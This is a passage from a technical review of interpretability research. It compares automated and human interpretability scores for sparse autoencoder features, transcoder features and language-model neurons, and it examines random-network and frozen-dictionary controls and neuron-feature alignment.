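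Cunningham et al. changed the thresholds but not the directions. In one variant, they gave neurons and random directions a proportionate negative bias and a ReLU. This raised simulation scores slightly at most on the usual mixture of top and random fragments. In another variant, they removed the bias from the features. The features still clearly outscored the neurons on the mixture, but they became almost useless for predicting the variation in random fragments.

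The learned directions seem to account for part of the advantage, while success on random fragments depends heavily on the threshold. The evidence is limited because it comes from one layer of a very small model, with 40 to 150 units of each kind.

The test also doesn't match densities, because thresholds of the same relative size can leave units firing at very different rates. With a threshold three standard deviations above its mean, a unit stays active on 0.13% of tokens if its values follow a bell curve, but on 1.8% if they fall off exponentially. The post does not report how often the adjusted neurons fired.

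### Keeping only the strongest neurons

Paulo and colleagues controlled the firing rate more directly by using top-k neurons. On each token, they kept the $k$ largest neuron activations and set the rest to zero. They then ran the same detection and fuzzing tests on neurons and features, with decile sampling.

If a layer has $n$ neurons, top-k neurons have a mean density of $k/n$. MLP layers in both tested models have 14,336 neurons, so $k = 32$ gives 0.22%.

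| Units | Mean density | Fuzzing (median) | Detection (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma 2 9B* | | | |
| Top 256 neurons | 1.8% | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Top 32 neurons | 0.22% | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | 0.2–0.4% | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| SAE, 131,000 features | 0.02–0.05% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| *Llama 3.1 8B* | | | |
| Top 256 neurons | 1.8% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Top 32 neurons | 0.22% | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| SAE on MLP outputs, 262,000 features | Not stated | 0.79 | 0.79 |
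| SAE on the residual stream, 262,000 features | Not stated | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The most useful comparison is between the top 32 neurons in Gemma and the smaller SAE, because their mean densities are close. The SAE leads by 0.11 on both tests, and differences in average firing rate can explain little of that gap. The larger SAE leads by a little more, but its features fire several times less often than the neurons, which helps them on detection.

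Keeping 32 neurons per token instead of 256 makes them eight times sparser, but it raised Gemma's scores by only 0.03 on fuzzing and 0.02 on detection. That eightfold cut is three halvings, and going from 32 neurons to one takes five more. As a rough extrapolation, if scores kept rising at the same rate per halving, keeping one neuron per token would give scores of about 0.67 on fuzzing and 0.62 on detection, still below those of the smaller SAE.

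In Llama, the neurons' median detection score was 0.53, barely above the 0.51 for random explanations. Three quarters of the top 32 neurons scored 0.59 or lower, while three quarters of the features from the MLP-output SAE scored 0.64 or higher. In Gemma, the scores of the neurons and the smaller SAE's features overlap more.

These densities assume that "neurons" means the hidden activations of an MLP layer, which the paper doesn't specify. If the neurons are instead coordinates of the MLP output or the residual stream, Gemma 2 9B has only 3,584. The top 32 would then have a mean density of 0.89%, at least twice that of the smaller SAE. More importantly, those coordinates would be a weak baseline.

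Even when two groups have the same mean density, the individual units in them may not. If 16 neurons were among the top 32 on every token, the other 14,320 would share the remaining 16 places and average 0.11%, half the nominal figure. Whether a neuron stays active also depends on the other neurons. Top-32 selection switches off a neuron with an activation of 3 on a token where 40 others exceed 3, but keeps it on where only ten do. An accurate explanation of what the neuron responds to would not predict this difference, so top-k selection may lower neurons' scores. Units in TopK SAEs compete in the same way, but their features learn under this competition, whereas researchers impose it on neurons after training.

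### Scoring an MLP layer as if it were a dictionary

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They start from the observation that an MLP layer already has the form of a dictionary. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and output weights $v_i$, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_i a_i v_i + b .$$

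Each neuron thus has an activation and a direction, as a dictionary feature does. This let the team run neurons through SAEBench without training anything. "Neurons" here means hidden activations, taken after the nonlinearity and gating. The team compared plain neurons and the top 10 neurons per token with published SAEs for the MLP output and, where available, transcoders.

These are the results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B:

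| Measure | SAE | Transcoder | Plain neurons | Top 10 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 |
| Variance explained | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Removal of spurious correlations | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Isolation | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.943 |

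In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the automated interpretability score was 0.817 for the SAE, 0.751 for plain neurons and 0.807 for the top 10 neurons. In both models, the SAE's lead shrank from about 0.07 to 0.01 once the neurons were made sparse. Weighting each neuron's activation by the length of its output vector changed almost nothing.

Ye and colleagues describe the SAEs' improvement as "observable but minimal" and say that differences between methods are mostly much smaller than the variation across seeds and layers. They report the SAE's Gemma score as 0.782 ± 0.274 and call the margin two standard errors of the mean, but it is about the size one would expect for two standard deviations across individual units. If so, the uncertainty in the mean is far smaller than ±0.274. Wang and colleagues scored 1,000 features per SAE on this test. With that many units of each kind, the 95%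 margin on a difference between two means would be about 0.012. The SAE's 0.07 lead over plain neurons would then be well outside that margin, and its 0.01 lead over sparse neurons would be within it.

The other measures give mixed results. Sparse probing tests how accurately a simple classifier can detect a given concept from a few units, and the top 10 neurons do worse on it than plain neurons. Absorption measures how far other features take over part of a simple concept, such as "begins with S", from the feature that mainly represents it, and neurons show very little of it. The SAE does best at removing spurious correlations, which is tested by switching off 20 units to stop a classifier from relying on, say, gender when it should predict profession. But the team found that this score changes widely with the number of units switched off, and gives it little weight.

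Isolation is the share of cases in which editing one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital, leaves its other attributes unchanged. Every method scores at least 0.94, but the edits changed the intended attribute in about 1% of cases or fewer. An edit that does nothing also scores high on isolation, so these scores are weak evidence for either side.

The top 10 neurons together reproduce only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, while the SAE, with roughly 100 features active per token, reproduces 70%. In Llama the figures are 24% and 59%. Sparse neurons may be nearly as easy to explain as features, but the ten strongest leave out most of the variance in the layer's output.

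### Which way does sparsity push the score?

By the paper's definition, a larger $k$ keeps more neurons and so makes them less sparse. In the main results, increasing sparsity by cutting the neurons from all 9,216 to ten raised the automated interpretability score from 0.710 to 0.772 and lowered sparse probing from 0.827 to 0.768. The caption of one graph mistakenly describes a higher $k$ as higher sparsity. The accompanying text makes the same mistake, so it reports that more sparsity improves sparse probing but lowers the automated score.

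The gain doesn't appear in every model. The team ran the same comparison on seven Pythia models, with MLP layers of 2,048 to 20,480 neurons. Keeping ten neurons raised the score from 0.727 to 0.766 in the smallest model, but changed it by at most 0.008 in either direction in the other six.

SAEBench's scoring floor may explain some of this. With ten neurons active, mean density is 0.49% in the smallest model, which has 2,048 neurons, and 0.05% in the largest, which has 20,480. If firing is independent, a judge that never picks any of the 14 stretches of text would score about 0.64 in the smallest model and 0.71 in the largest. The top 10 neurons scored 0.766 and 0.698, respectively. In the largest model, the explanations did no better than never picking anything, so we can't tell from that score whether sparsity made the neurons any clearer.

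The same calculation changes the main comparison in Gemma 2 2B. Ten of the 9,216 neurons are active on each token, a mean density of 0.11%, while the SAE has about 100 of its 16,384 features active, or 0.61%. The neurons are therefore more than five times sparser than the SAE features, rather than equally sparse.

| | Top 10 neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Mean density | 0.11% | 0.61% |
| Random 21-token stretches with a firing | 2.3% | 12% |
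| Score for never picking a stretch | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Reported score | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Margin over never picking | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Measured this way, the SAE's lead is 0.08 instead of 0.01, which is close to the most this correction could add. Real firings cluster, which would push the SAE's floor up towards 0.71. The floor would also rise if a few very common features pull up the average, because the typical feature would then fire less than 0.61% of the time. In the extreme case, SAE features and neurons would be about level. Without the densities of individual units, we can't tell where the true lead falls between about zero and 0.08.

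The calculation assumes the standard mix, in which four of the 14 stretches are chosen because they activate the unit. Ye and colleagues describe exactly two active stretches. If that were true, a judge that picked no stretches would score 12 out of 14, or 0.86, higher than any method in their main results. But they ran SAEBench's own code, so their description is probably a simplification.

Plain neurons fire far more often, so the score an uninformed judge could get is different for them. The rise from 0.710 to 0.772 therefore combines any real gain in interpretability with a change in that baseline.

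The team keeps the ten activations with the largest *absolute* values, so some are negative, but SAEBench counts a unit as active only when its activation is positive. It therefore doesn't score the neurons' negative activations. If about half of the kept activations are negative, SAEBench counts the neurons as active on only about 0.05% of tokens.

### Two hundred units rated by hand

One author also rated 50 randomly chosen units of each kind from the same Gemma layer, without being told which kind each unit was. The rater saw the ten texts that activated each unit most strongly, out of 200 million tokens, and sorted the units into three groups. "Superficial" units respond to a surface pattern such as the word "the", "conceptual" units respond to a broader idea such as recipes, and "uninterpretable" units show no clear pattern. The rater also guessed each unit's kind, and random guesses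 would be right 25% of the time.

| Origin | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable | Origin guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 | 86% |
| Top 10 neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 | 28% |
| SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 | 13% |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 | 18% |

The rater found 15 SAE features interpretable, compared with 14 plain neurons, 18 top-10 neurons and 27 transcoder features. But the rater could recognise plain neurons by the size and spread of their activations, so the blinding failed for that group. Any expectations the rater had about neurons could therefore have affected those 50 ratings, in either direction. The comparison between the sparse top-10 neurons and the features is more trustworthy, because the blinding worked for the other three groups.

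With 50 units per group, that comparison can rule out very little. The SAE's rate was 6 percentage points below the top 10 neurons' rate, with a 95% margin of about 18 points, so the SAE could be anywhere from 24 points worse to 12 points better. Reliably detecting a difference between 30% and 40% would take about 350 units per group. Only the transcoder's leads of 26 points over plain neurons and 24 points over the SAE exceed their margins of about 19 points, and most of each lead comes from superficial units.

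This result looks very different from the human ratings by Bricken and colleagues, in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 and features scored 12. That study used examples from across the activation range, whereas this one used only the ten strongest, which makes units with mixed weaker activations look more interpretable than they are. More surprisingly, 35 of the 50 SAE features seemed uninterpretable. Either this rater was much stricter or this SAE was much less clear than the dictionary in the earlier study, and the data aren't enough to determine which.

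### Why the two studies disagree

Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B but got different results. Paulo and colleagues found a gap of 0.26 on detection between the MLP-output SAE and the top 32 neurons, while Ye and colleagues found a gap of 0.01 on the similar SAEBench test between their MLP-output SAE and the top 10 neurons.

| | Paulo and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts chosen because they activate the unit | 100, spread over deciles | 4, two of them the strongest |
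| Other contexts | 100 inactive | 10 random |
| Score for never picking a context | 0.50 | About 0.63 to 0.71 |
| Neurons kept per token | 32 or 256 | 10 |
| Features in the Llama SAE | 262,000 | 32,000 |
| Explainer and scorer | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
| SAE's lead in Llama | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| SAE's lead in Gemma | 0.11 (9B model) | 0.01 (2B model) |

The choice of model can't be the main reason, since the disagreement is largest on the model they share. The choice of dictionary probably isn't either. In Paulo and colleagues' tests on Gemma, an SAE with eight times as many features scored only 0.04 higher on detection. They also found that changing $k$ eightfold moved the neurons' scores by at most 0.03.

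The mix of contexts matters more, and we can calculate part of its effect. For a unit that almost never fires in random text, a recall of $r$ and a false-alarm rate of $f$ give these two scores:

$$S_{\text{detection}} = \frac{r + (1-f)}{2}, \qquad S_{\text{SAEBench}} = \frac{4r + 10(1-f)}{14}.$$

If neurons and features differ only in $r$, a gap in detection scores becomes four sevenths as large on SAEBench. For example, if $f$ is 0.1 for both, the median detection scores of 0.70 for Gemma's smaller SAE and 0.59 for the top 32 neurons correspond to $r = 0.50$ and $r = 0.28$. The same units would score 0.79 and 0.72 on SAEBench. The Gemma gap would shrink from 0.11 to 0.06, and the Llama gap from 0.26 to 0.15. If the units differed only in their false alarm rate $f$, the gap would grow instead. The formula is exact, but nobody has measured how $r$ and $f$ differ between the neurons and features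 in these two studies.

Differences in how strongly the tested contexts activate a neuron or feature could account for much of the remaining gap. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this directly in another model and found that neurons were roughly level with transcoder features on the strongest contexts but behind across the whole range. SAEBench rarely tests weak activations, while decile sampling tests them as often as strong ones. This explanation is still a conjecture for the gap in Llama, because neither team scored its neurons both ways.

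Density probably makes the SAE's lead in the second study look smaller than it is, as the calculation for Gemma 2 2B showed. The explainer and scorer may also matter, but neither team reports varying them for its top-k neurons.

Ordinary variation in the scoring process is a less likely cause. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the corpus, the random draw of contexts, the explainer and the wording of explanations for SAE features in two models. Together these choices accounted for more of the variance in scores than the SAE's design did. Scores for individual features were so unstable that the ten best features on detection from one random draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict. Averages were much more stable. In Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora,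 a range far smaller than the gaps Paulo and colleagues report. Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing results deserve less weight, because van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing unreliable under every change they tried. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* did not test neurons, so it can't show whether a change of corpus or explainer affects neurons and features differently.

Paulo and colleagues' study is the better test of sparsity of the two, because its Gemma comparison roughly matches mean densities and both groups have the same floor. But it is unclear which neurons they scored. A median of 0.53 in Llama is very low for a model in which Choi and colleagues found good descriptions for many hidden activations, even though their test used mostly strong contexts. If the neurons were coordinates of the MLP output or the residual stream, we could learn little about MLP neurons from the 0.11 gap in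 Gemma. Repeating the decile test on the top 32 hidden activations of either model would settle the matter.

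## How much of the score would a random dictionary also get?

Besides making neurons sparser, researchers can test why dictionary features score higher by randomising part of the system and measuring how much of the dictionary's score remains. This control shows what score the method gives without learned structure. Researchers have randomised three different parts of the system, and each control tests something different.

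| Control | What is random | What stays the same | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained dictionary on a trained model | All the dictionary's directions | The language model, the text and the number of active features | Whether training the dictionary matters |
| Dictionary trained on a random network | The language model's weights | The text and the dictionary's size, sparsity and training | Whether the score needs anything the language model learned |
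| Partly frozen dictionary on a trained model | The encoder or the decoder | The language model, the text and the training of the other parts | Whether the score needs that part to be learned |

### An untrained dictionary

Paulo and colleagues built an untrained top-k SAE from 131,072 random directions of equal length, using the same directions to encode and decode. They kept the 50 largest activations on each token. Each feature is therefore active on 0.04% of tokens on average, similar to their trained SAE of the same size for Gemma 2 9B.

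| Units scored | Fuzzing (median) | Detection (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Units with random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Untrained SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Top 32 neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Top 32 neurons, Gemma 2 9B | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Trained SAE, 131,000 features, Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.74 |

On detection, the trained SAE beats random explanations by 0.23 and the untrained one by 0.03, so rare firing accounts for little of the trained SAE's score on this test. But the two SAEs match only in mean density. Without learned thresholds, some random directions may be among the top 50 on almost every token, while others hardly ever fire.

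The low score makes sense geometrically. The residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given concept's direction. Even the closest of 131,072 random directions reaches only about 0.07. A random feature therefore fires when many small, unrelated contributions add up, and such a mixture is hard to describe in a sentence.

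The top 32 neurons in Llama scored no higher than this untrained dictionary. But the paper doesn't identify those neurons, and the team matched the untrained dictionary's sparsity to that of the Gemma dictionaries.

The team also tested how features affect the model's output by adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model generated text. They then measured how much more plausible the resulting text made the feature's explanation to a second model. Adding any direction strongly enough makes the output easy to describe, so they compared features at strengths that changed the next-token probabilities by the same amount. At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, trained features scored clearly higher than random ones. Random features had no explainable effect even in late layers.

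### A dictionary trained on a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They used Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared SAEs trained on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
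- a model with all weights redrawn from bell curves that match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input, and their counterparts at the output);
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a negative control, which keeps the trained model but gives every occurrence of a token a fresh random embedding.

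In the main experiments, each SAE kept 32 features active per token and had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, so mean density was the same for every version of a given model. The team trained each SAE on 100 million tokens and scored 100 of its features by fuzzing, with Llama 3.1 70B as explainer and scorer. They measured AUC, which here is the chance that the scorer ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5.

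The SAEs trained on random networks scored much closer to the one trained on the real model than to the negative control. The paper plots the averages without listing them, but it gives scores for individual, randomly sampled features in the largest model. Averaging the two features listed for each of layers 0, 4, 8 and 12 gives:

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Mean fuzzing score, eight features |
|---|---|
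| Trained | 0.92 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.83 |
| Negative control | 0.51 |

With eight features per version, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the trained and random networks is more than 0.1, so a lead of 0.09 could be due to chance. The gap to the negative control is far too large to be chance.

Training the SAEs on more data, a billion tokens, gave similar results for the two models the team checked. For Pythia-1B, an SAE with only twice as many features as dimensions and four active per token also had interpretability scores similar to those of the standard SAEs, even though it reconstructed the activations much less well.

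The team drew a narrower conclusion in the second version of the paper than in the first. In the first, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, they took the result to suggest that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the second, they faulted the measurement instead. They wrote that average scores can be surprisingly similar "under certain conditions", and that this does not mean SAEs on trained models fail to learn meaningful features. I think the evidence supports only the second conclusion, because two dictionaries can get the same average score from very different features.

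The features did differ. For each feature, the team took its strongest contexts, added up its activation on each distinct token $t$, and turned the totals into shares $p_t$. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

is zero if the feature responds to a single token and grows as its activation spreads over more tokens. In trained models it rose with depth. In random networks it stayed low. At layer 12 of the largest model, the two listed features have entropies of 0.44 and 0.16 in the trained version, but 0.03 and 0.03 in the random one.

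The relation between entropy and score also differed between the trained and random networks. In random networks, features that responded to many tokens tended to have poor explanations. The trained model also had features that responded to many tokens but scored well, such as one for parts of surnames, with an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90. The average score doesn't separate the trained model from the random ones, but this combination of high entropy and a high score does. High entropy alone doesn't make a feature abstract, since a feature for digits would also respond to several tokens.

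Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that did find a difference between trained and random models. In one, Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a random version of their one-layer model. Many of the dictionary's features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. The other study used models trained on board games.

### Why random networks have explainable features

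Text already has sparse structure before any network processes it. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ lists the strengths of many concepts, most of them zero, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon .$$

The directions have changed, but the list $z$ is the same. As long as $W$ keeps different directions distinct, an SAE can still recover which concepts were present, even if $W$ is random.

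In language, the simplest such concepts are tokens. Only one of roughly 50,000 is present at each position, and each has its own embedding. In the 4,096 dimensions of Pythia-6.9B, two random embeddings typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, so they are easy to tell apart. The residual stream carries the embedding forward, and each layer only adds to it. The SAE has about 262,000 features, or five for every token in the vocabulary, which is enough to give many tokens a feature of their own.

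Such features are easy to explain. In the version with random weights and trained embeddings, one feature at layer 16 responded to the word "record", with an entropy of 0.001, and scored 0.97. An explanation can score well even if it gets the word's meaning wrong. A feature at layer 12 fired on "hand", mostly in the phrase "on the other hand". The explainer described it as references to body parts or objects held in the hand, and this scored 0.92, presumably because the scorer only had to check whether the word "hand" was marked.

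A random network might also create sparse structure of its own. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random MLP and measured how well SAEs could reconstruct the data with few active features before and after. The data was either a mixture of sparse features or Gaussian noise. The mixture was much easier to reconstruct this way than the noise before the MLP, but only slightly easier after it, because the noise came out looking almost as sparse as the mixture.

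The team leaves open which process matters more. The negative control suggests to me that the features are explainable because of the link between a token and its embedding. Scores fell to chance when that link was broken, even though the noise had passed through a full transformer. This isn't a clean test, because the control used a trained transformer.

### The neurons of a random network

In a related control without a dictionary, Ye and colleagues randomised the weights of two models and ran SAEBench's automated interpretability test on the resulting MLP neurons.

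| Units | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons of the random network | 0.679 | 0.656 |
| Neurons of the trained model | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Top 10 neurons of the trained model | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.782 | 0.817 |

Training the language model raised the neurons' score by only 0.03 in Gemma and 0.10 in Llama. The random network is a fair baseline for the plain neurons, but not for the top-k neurons or SAE features, because they fire much more rarely and rarity changes this score. Their baselines would be the top 10 neurons of the random network and an SAE trained on that network, and the paper reports neither.

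On sparse probing, another SAEBench measure, the random network's neurons scored 0.798 in Gemma, above the 0.768 of the trained model's top 10 neurons. Random neurons evidently preserve enough information about the text for a classifier to detect its topic or language, which is consistent with the idea that random maps keep the structure of their input.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and froze parts of the SAE. They trained on 500 million tokens of web text, using the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B (layers 12 and 19) and Llama 3 8B (layer 16). Each SAE had 32 times as many features as the stream has dimensions. Besides ordinary SAEs, they trained three restricted versions:

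- **Frozen decoder:** every feature keeps a random output direction, while the encoder learns when the feature fires.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each output direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The encoder learns freely.
- **Frozen encoder:** each feature reads a fixed random direction of the activations. Only its threshold and its output direction are learned.

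For the interpretability test, they drew 200 live features from each SAE. Each SAE had an average of 160 features active per token. GPT-4o mini explained each feature using up to 15 of the contexts that activated it most strongly, then judged 50 sequences that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 that did not.

The paper's summary says the baselines match fully trained SAEs, with interpretability scores of 0.87 against 0.90. It doesn't say which baseline scored 0.87. The closest figure in the detailed results is 0.88, for the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE. The main results for that design, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, are:

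| Version | Interpretability | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Plotted only | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | About 30% of features above 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. The summary's sparse probing figure, 0.69, comes from the frozen decoder, while its figures for variance explained and causal editing come from the soft-frozen one. Across layers, models and designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

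Some of the ties are also uninformative. The causal editing score averages how often edits change the intended attribute and how often they leave other attributes unchanged, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. In Llama, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

A more basic weakness of the interpretability result is that such a test depends on when a feature fires, not on its output direction, as Chanin's shuffled decoder showed. The encoder determines when a feature fires. Freezing the decoder affects training, since the encoder has to learn to work with random output directions. But if an SAE with a frozen decoder scores well, it has still learned when its features should fire.

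The soft-frozen decoder isn't very random either. The team calculates that a concept's direction has almost no chance of lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting points. That calculation concerns an exact match. Let $r$ be a random starting direction and $c$ a concept's direction perpendicular to it. The direction

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,c$$

satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept, where a random direction would typically have 0.02. The team did try limits as strict as 0.95, which still allow 0.31. Probing and editing scores fell only a little, but they report no interpretability scores for these SAEs.

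They chose 0.8 because an ordinary SAE also stays close to its initial values early in training. After 10% of training, the decoder directions of a JumpReLU SAE still had similarities of around 0.8 with their initial values, although the SAE already explained 82% of the variance. This could mean that ordinary SAEs learn little about directions. It could equally mean that the limit barely restricts the SAE, in which case it is unsurprising that the scores were so close (0.88 against 0.90).

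An experiment with artificial data gives the first reading some support. The team built activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with realistic differences in how often each feature occurred. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. So an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well with mostly wrong directions, though the experiment didn't measure how explainable those directions would be.

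The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for interpretability, because the encoder determines what each feature responds to. It does much worse than the trained SAE. If 30% of its features score above 0.7, its mean can be at most $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.79$, which is at least 0.11 below the trained SAE's. Still, 30% is far more than guessing would produce, since a judge guessing on 100 sequences would score above 0.7 less than once in 10,000 tries. It is also far more than the untrained SAE of Paulo and colleagues achieved, where three quarters of the features scored 0.59 or lower on detection. The frozen encoder's learned thresholds may explain some of that difference, and the two tests also use different contexts and judges.

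Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### What this means for neurons

A high score alone is weak evidence that a dictionary has found something the model learned, since an SAE trained on a random network can score nearly as well. But this does not show that neurons are as interpretable as features. Neither Heap and colleagues nor Korznikov and colleagues scored a trained model's neurons. If features scored 0.85 on both trained and random networks and neurons scored 0.60, features would still score 0.25 higher than neurons.

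One study scored neurons, trained SAEs and an untrained SAE on detection in Gemma 2 9B. The trained SAEs beat the untrained one by 0.16 and 0.20, while the top 32 neurons beat it by only 0.05.

The results from random networks raise a doubt about where the dictionary's lead comes from. An MLP layer in Pythia-6.9B has 16,384 neurons, too few for each of 50,000 tokens to have its own, while the SAE has enough features for all of them. Suppose 40% of a dictionary's features respond to single tokens and score 0.95, and the rest score 0.65, the same as the neurons. The dictionary then averages 0.77 and leads by 0.12, even though its other features are no more interpretable than neurons.

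The hand ratings by Ye and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether this happens in practice. Most of the transcoder's lead over the top 10 neurons came from features that responded to surface patterns, but the SAE had fewer such features than those neurons did.

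## Do dictionaries capture concepts that no neuron carries?

Researchers test the third claim, that dictionary features capture concepts no neuron carries, by looking for the neuron that best matches each feature. The result depends on how they measure a match. A feature with no good match could be a concept that the model spreads over several neurons, or something that dictionary training added.

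### Why a low correlation proves little

Templeton and colleagues sampled features from their smallest SAE, which has about a million features, and correlated each one's activations with those of every MLP neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the sampled features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The team also inspected the best-matching neurons for a random set of features and saw almost no resemblance in meaning between the features and the neurons.

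Features in this SAE fire very rarely, however, and that alone can produce a low correlation. Suppose a neuron computes $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, where $z$ is symmetric around zero, so the neuron is active on half of all tokens. A feature reads the same $z$ but has a threshold, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(z - \theta)$, and fires on a smaller fraction $p$ of tokens. It is a copy of the neuron without the weaker activations. If $z$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the average of $a \times f$ is exactly $p$, and the correlation is

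$$\rho = \frac{p - m_a m_f}{s_a s_f},$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each unit's activations, counting the zeros. The last column below repeats the calculation for values of $z$ that fall off exponentially on both sides, which is closer to how gated neurons behave.

| Density of the feature | Correlation, bell curve | Correlation, exponential tails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.82 |
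| 1% | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 0.1% | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 1 in 3,500 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The average feature in the million-feature SAE fires on fewer than one token in 3,400, so a thresholded copy of such a neuron would have a correlation with it far below 0.3. Inspecting the best matches is only a partial safeguard, because another neuron that fires rarely on related text could correlate more strongly with the feature than the neuron it copies.

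*Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* makes the opposite objection, that 0.3 is surprisingly high. The post estimates that the test covered about 240,000 neurons, and in a simulation with random activations the best correlation stayed below 0.02. This is close to the maximum expected by chance with 100,000 tokens, about $\sqrt{2\ln(240{,}000)/100{,}000} \approx 0.016$. But a correlation of 0.3 shows only that two units are not independent, not that they mean the same thing. For example, if one unit responds to French recipes and another to French law, both fire more on French text.

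A unit's strongest activations give a better test, because thresholding a neuron doesn't change them. Bricken and colleagues searched for Arabic script in the top 20 examples of each of the 512 neurons in their one-layer model. Only one neuron had any, and it had a single example. A similar search for Hebrew found none. The direction of their Arabic feature has coefficients of magnitude at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. So at least two concepts in this small model have a dictionary feature but no corresponding neuron.

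### Comparing directions

Researchers can also avoid the density problem by comparing weights. Ye and colleagues compared the output directions of the 9,216 neurons in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B with those of a transcoder's 16,384 features, using cosine similarity. They matched each feature to its most similar neuron and each neuron to its most similar feature. To see how similarity relates to meaning, they judged ten pairs by hand from each band of similarity values. They called a pair aligned if its similarity was above 0.9, and a unit unaligned if its best match was below 0.3.

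By these thresholds, 66% of the features and 41% of the neurons were unaligned. Only 527 pairs were aligned, involving 3.2% of the features and 5.7% of the neurons. Many of the remaining features could be mixtures of a few neurons. A direction made of equal parts of $n$ perpendicular neuron directions has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each, so a feature spread evenly over four neurons would have a similarity of 0.5 with each, and one spread evenly over twelve would have 0.29 and count as unaligned.

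The 66% unaligned share may be too high. The search, as the team defines it, takes the largest cosine, so it doesn't count a feature that matches the negative side of a gated neuron, with a cosine near −1. About 5,500 features had a best match of at least 0.3. If another 5,500 match a neuron only on its negative side, the unaligned share drops to 32%.

The team also sorted samples of aligned and unaligned units by hand, using the same three categories as in their earlier ratings.

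| Sample | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned pairs | 7 | 16 | 27 |
| Neurons without a match | 1 | 8 | 41 |
| Transcoder features without a match | 6 | 14 | 23 |

The last row adds up to 43, although the team's figure of 28% conceptual implies a sample of 50. Depending on which total is right, the rater found 40–47% of the unmatched features interpretable. That is about the same as the 46% for aligned pairs, in which a feature copies a neuron, and well above the 18% for unmatched neurons. Being interpretable doesn't establish that the model uses these features, since dictionaries trained on random networks also contain explainable features.

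### Features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski use a definition that covers both what a feature reads and what it writes. Let $e$ and $d$ be the feature's encoder and decoder directions, $w_g$ and $w_u$ a gated neuron's two sets of input weights, and $v$ its output weights. The feature is neuron-aligned if, for the same neuron and the same choice of sign,

$$\cos(e,\; w_g \pm w_u) > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(d,\; \pm v) > \tau .$$

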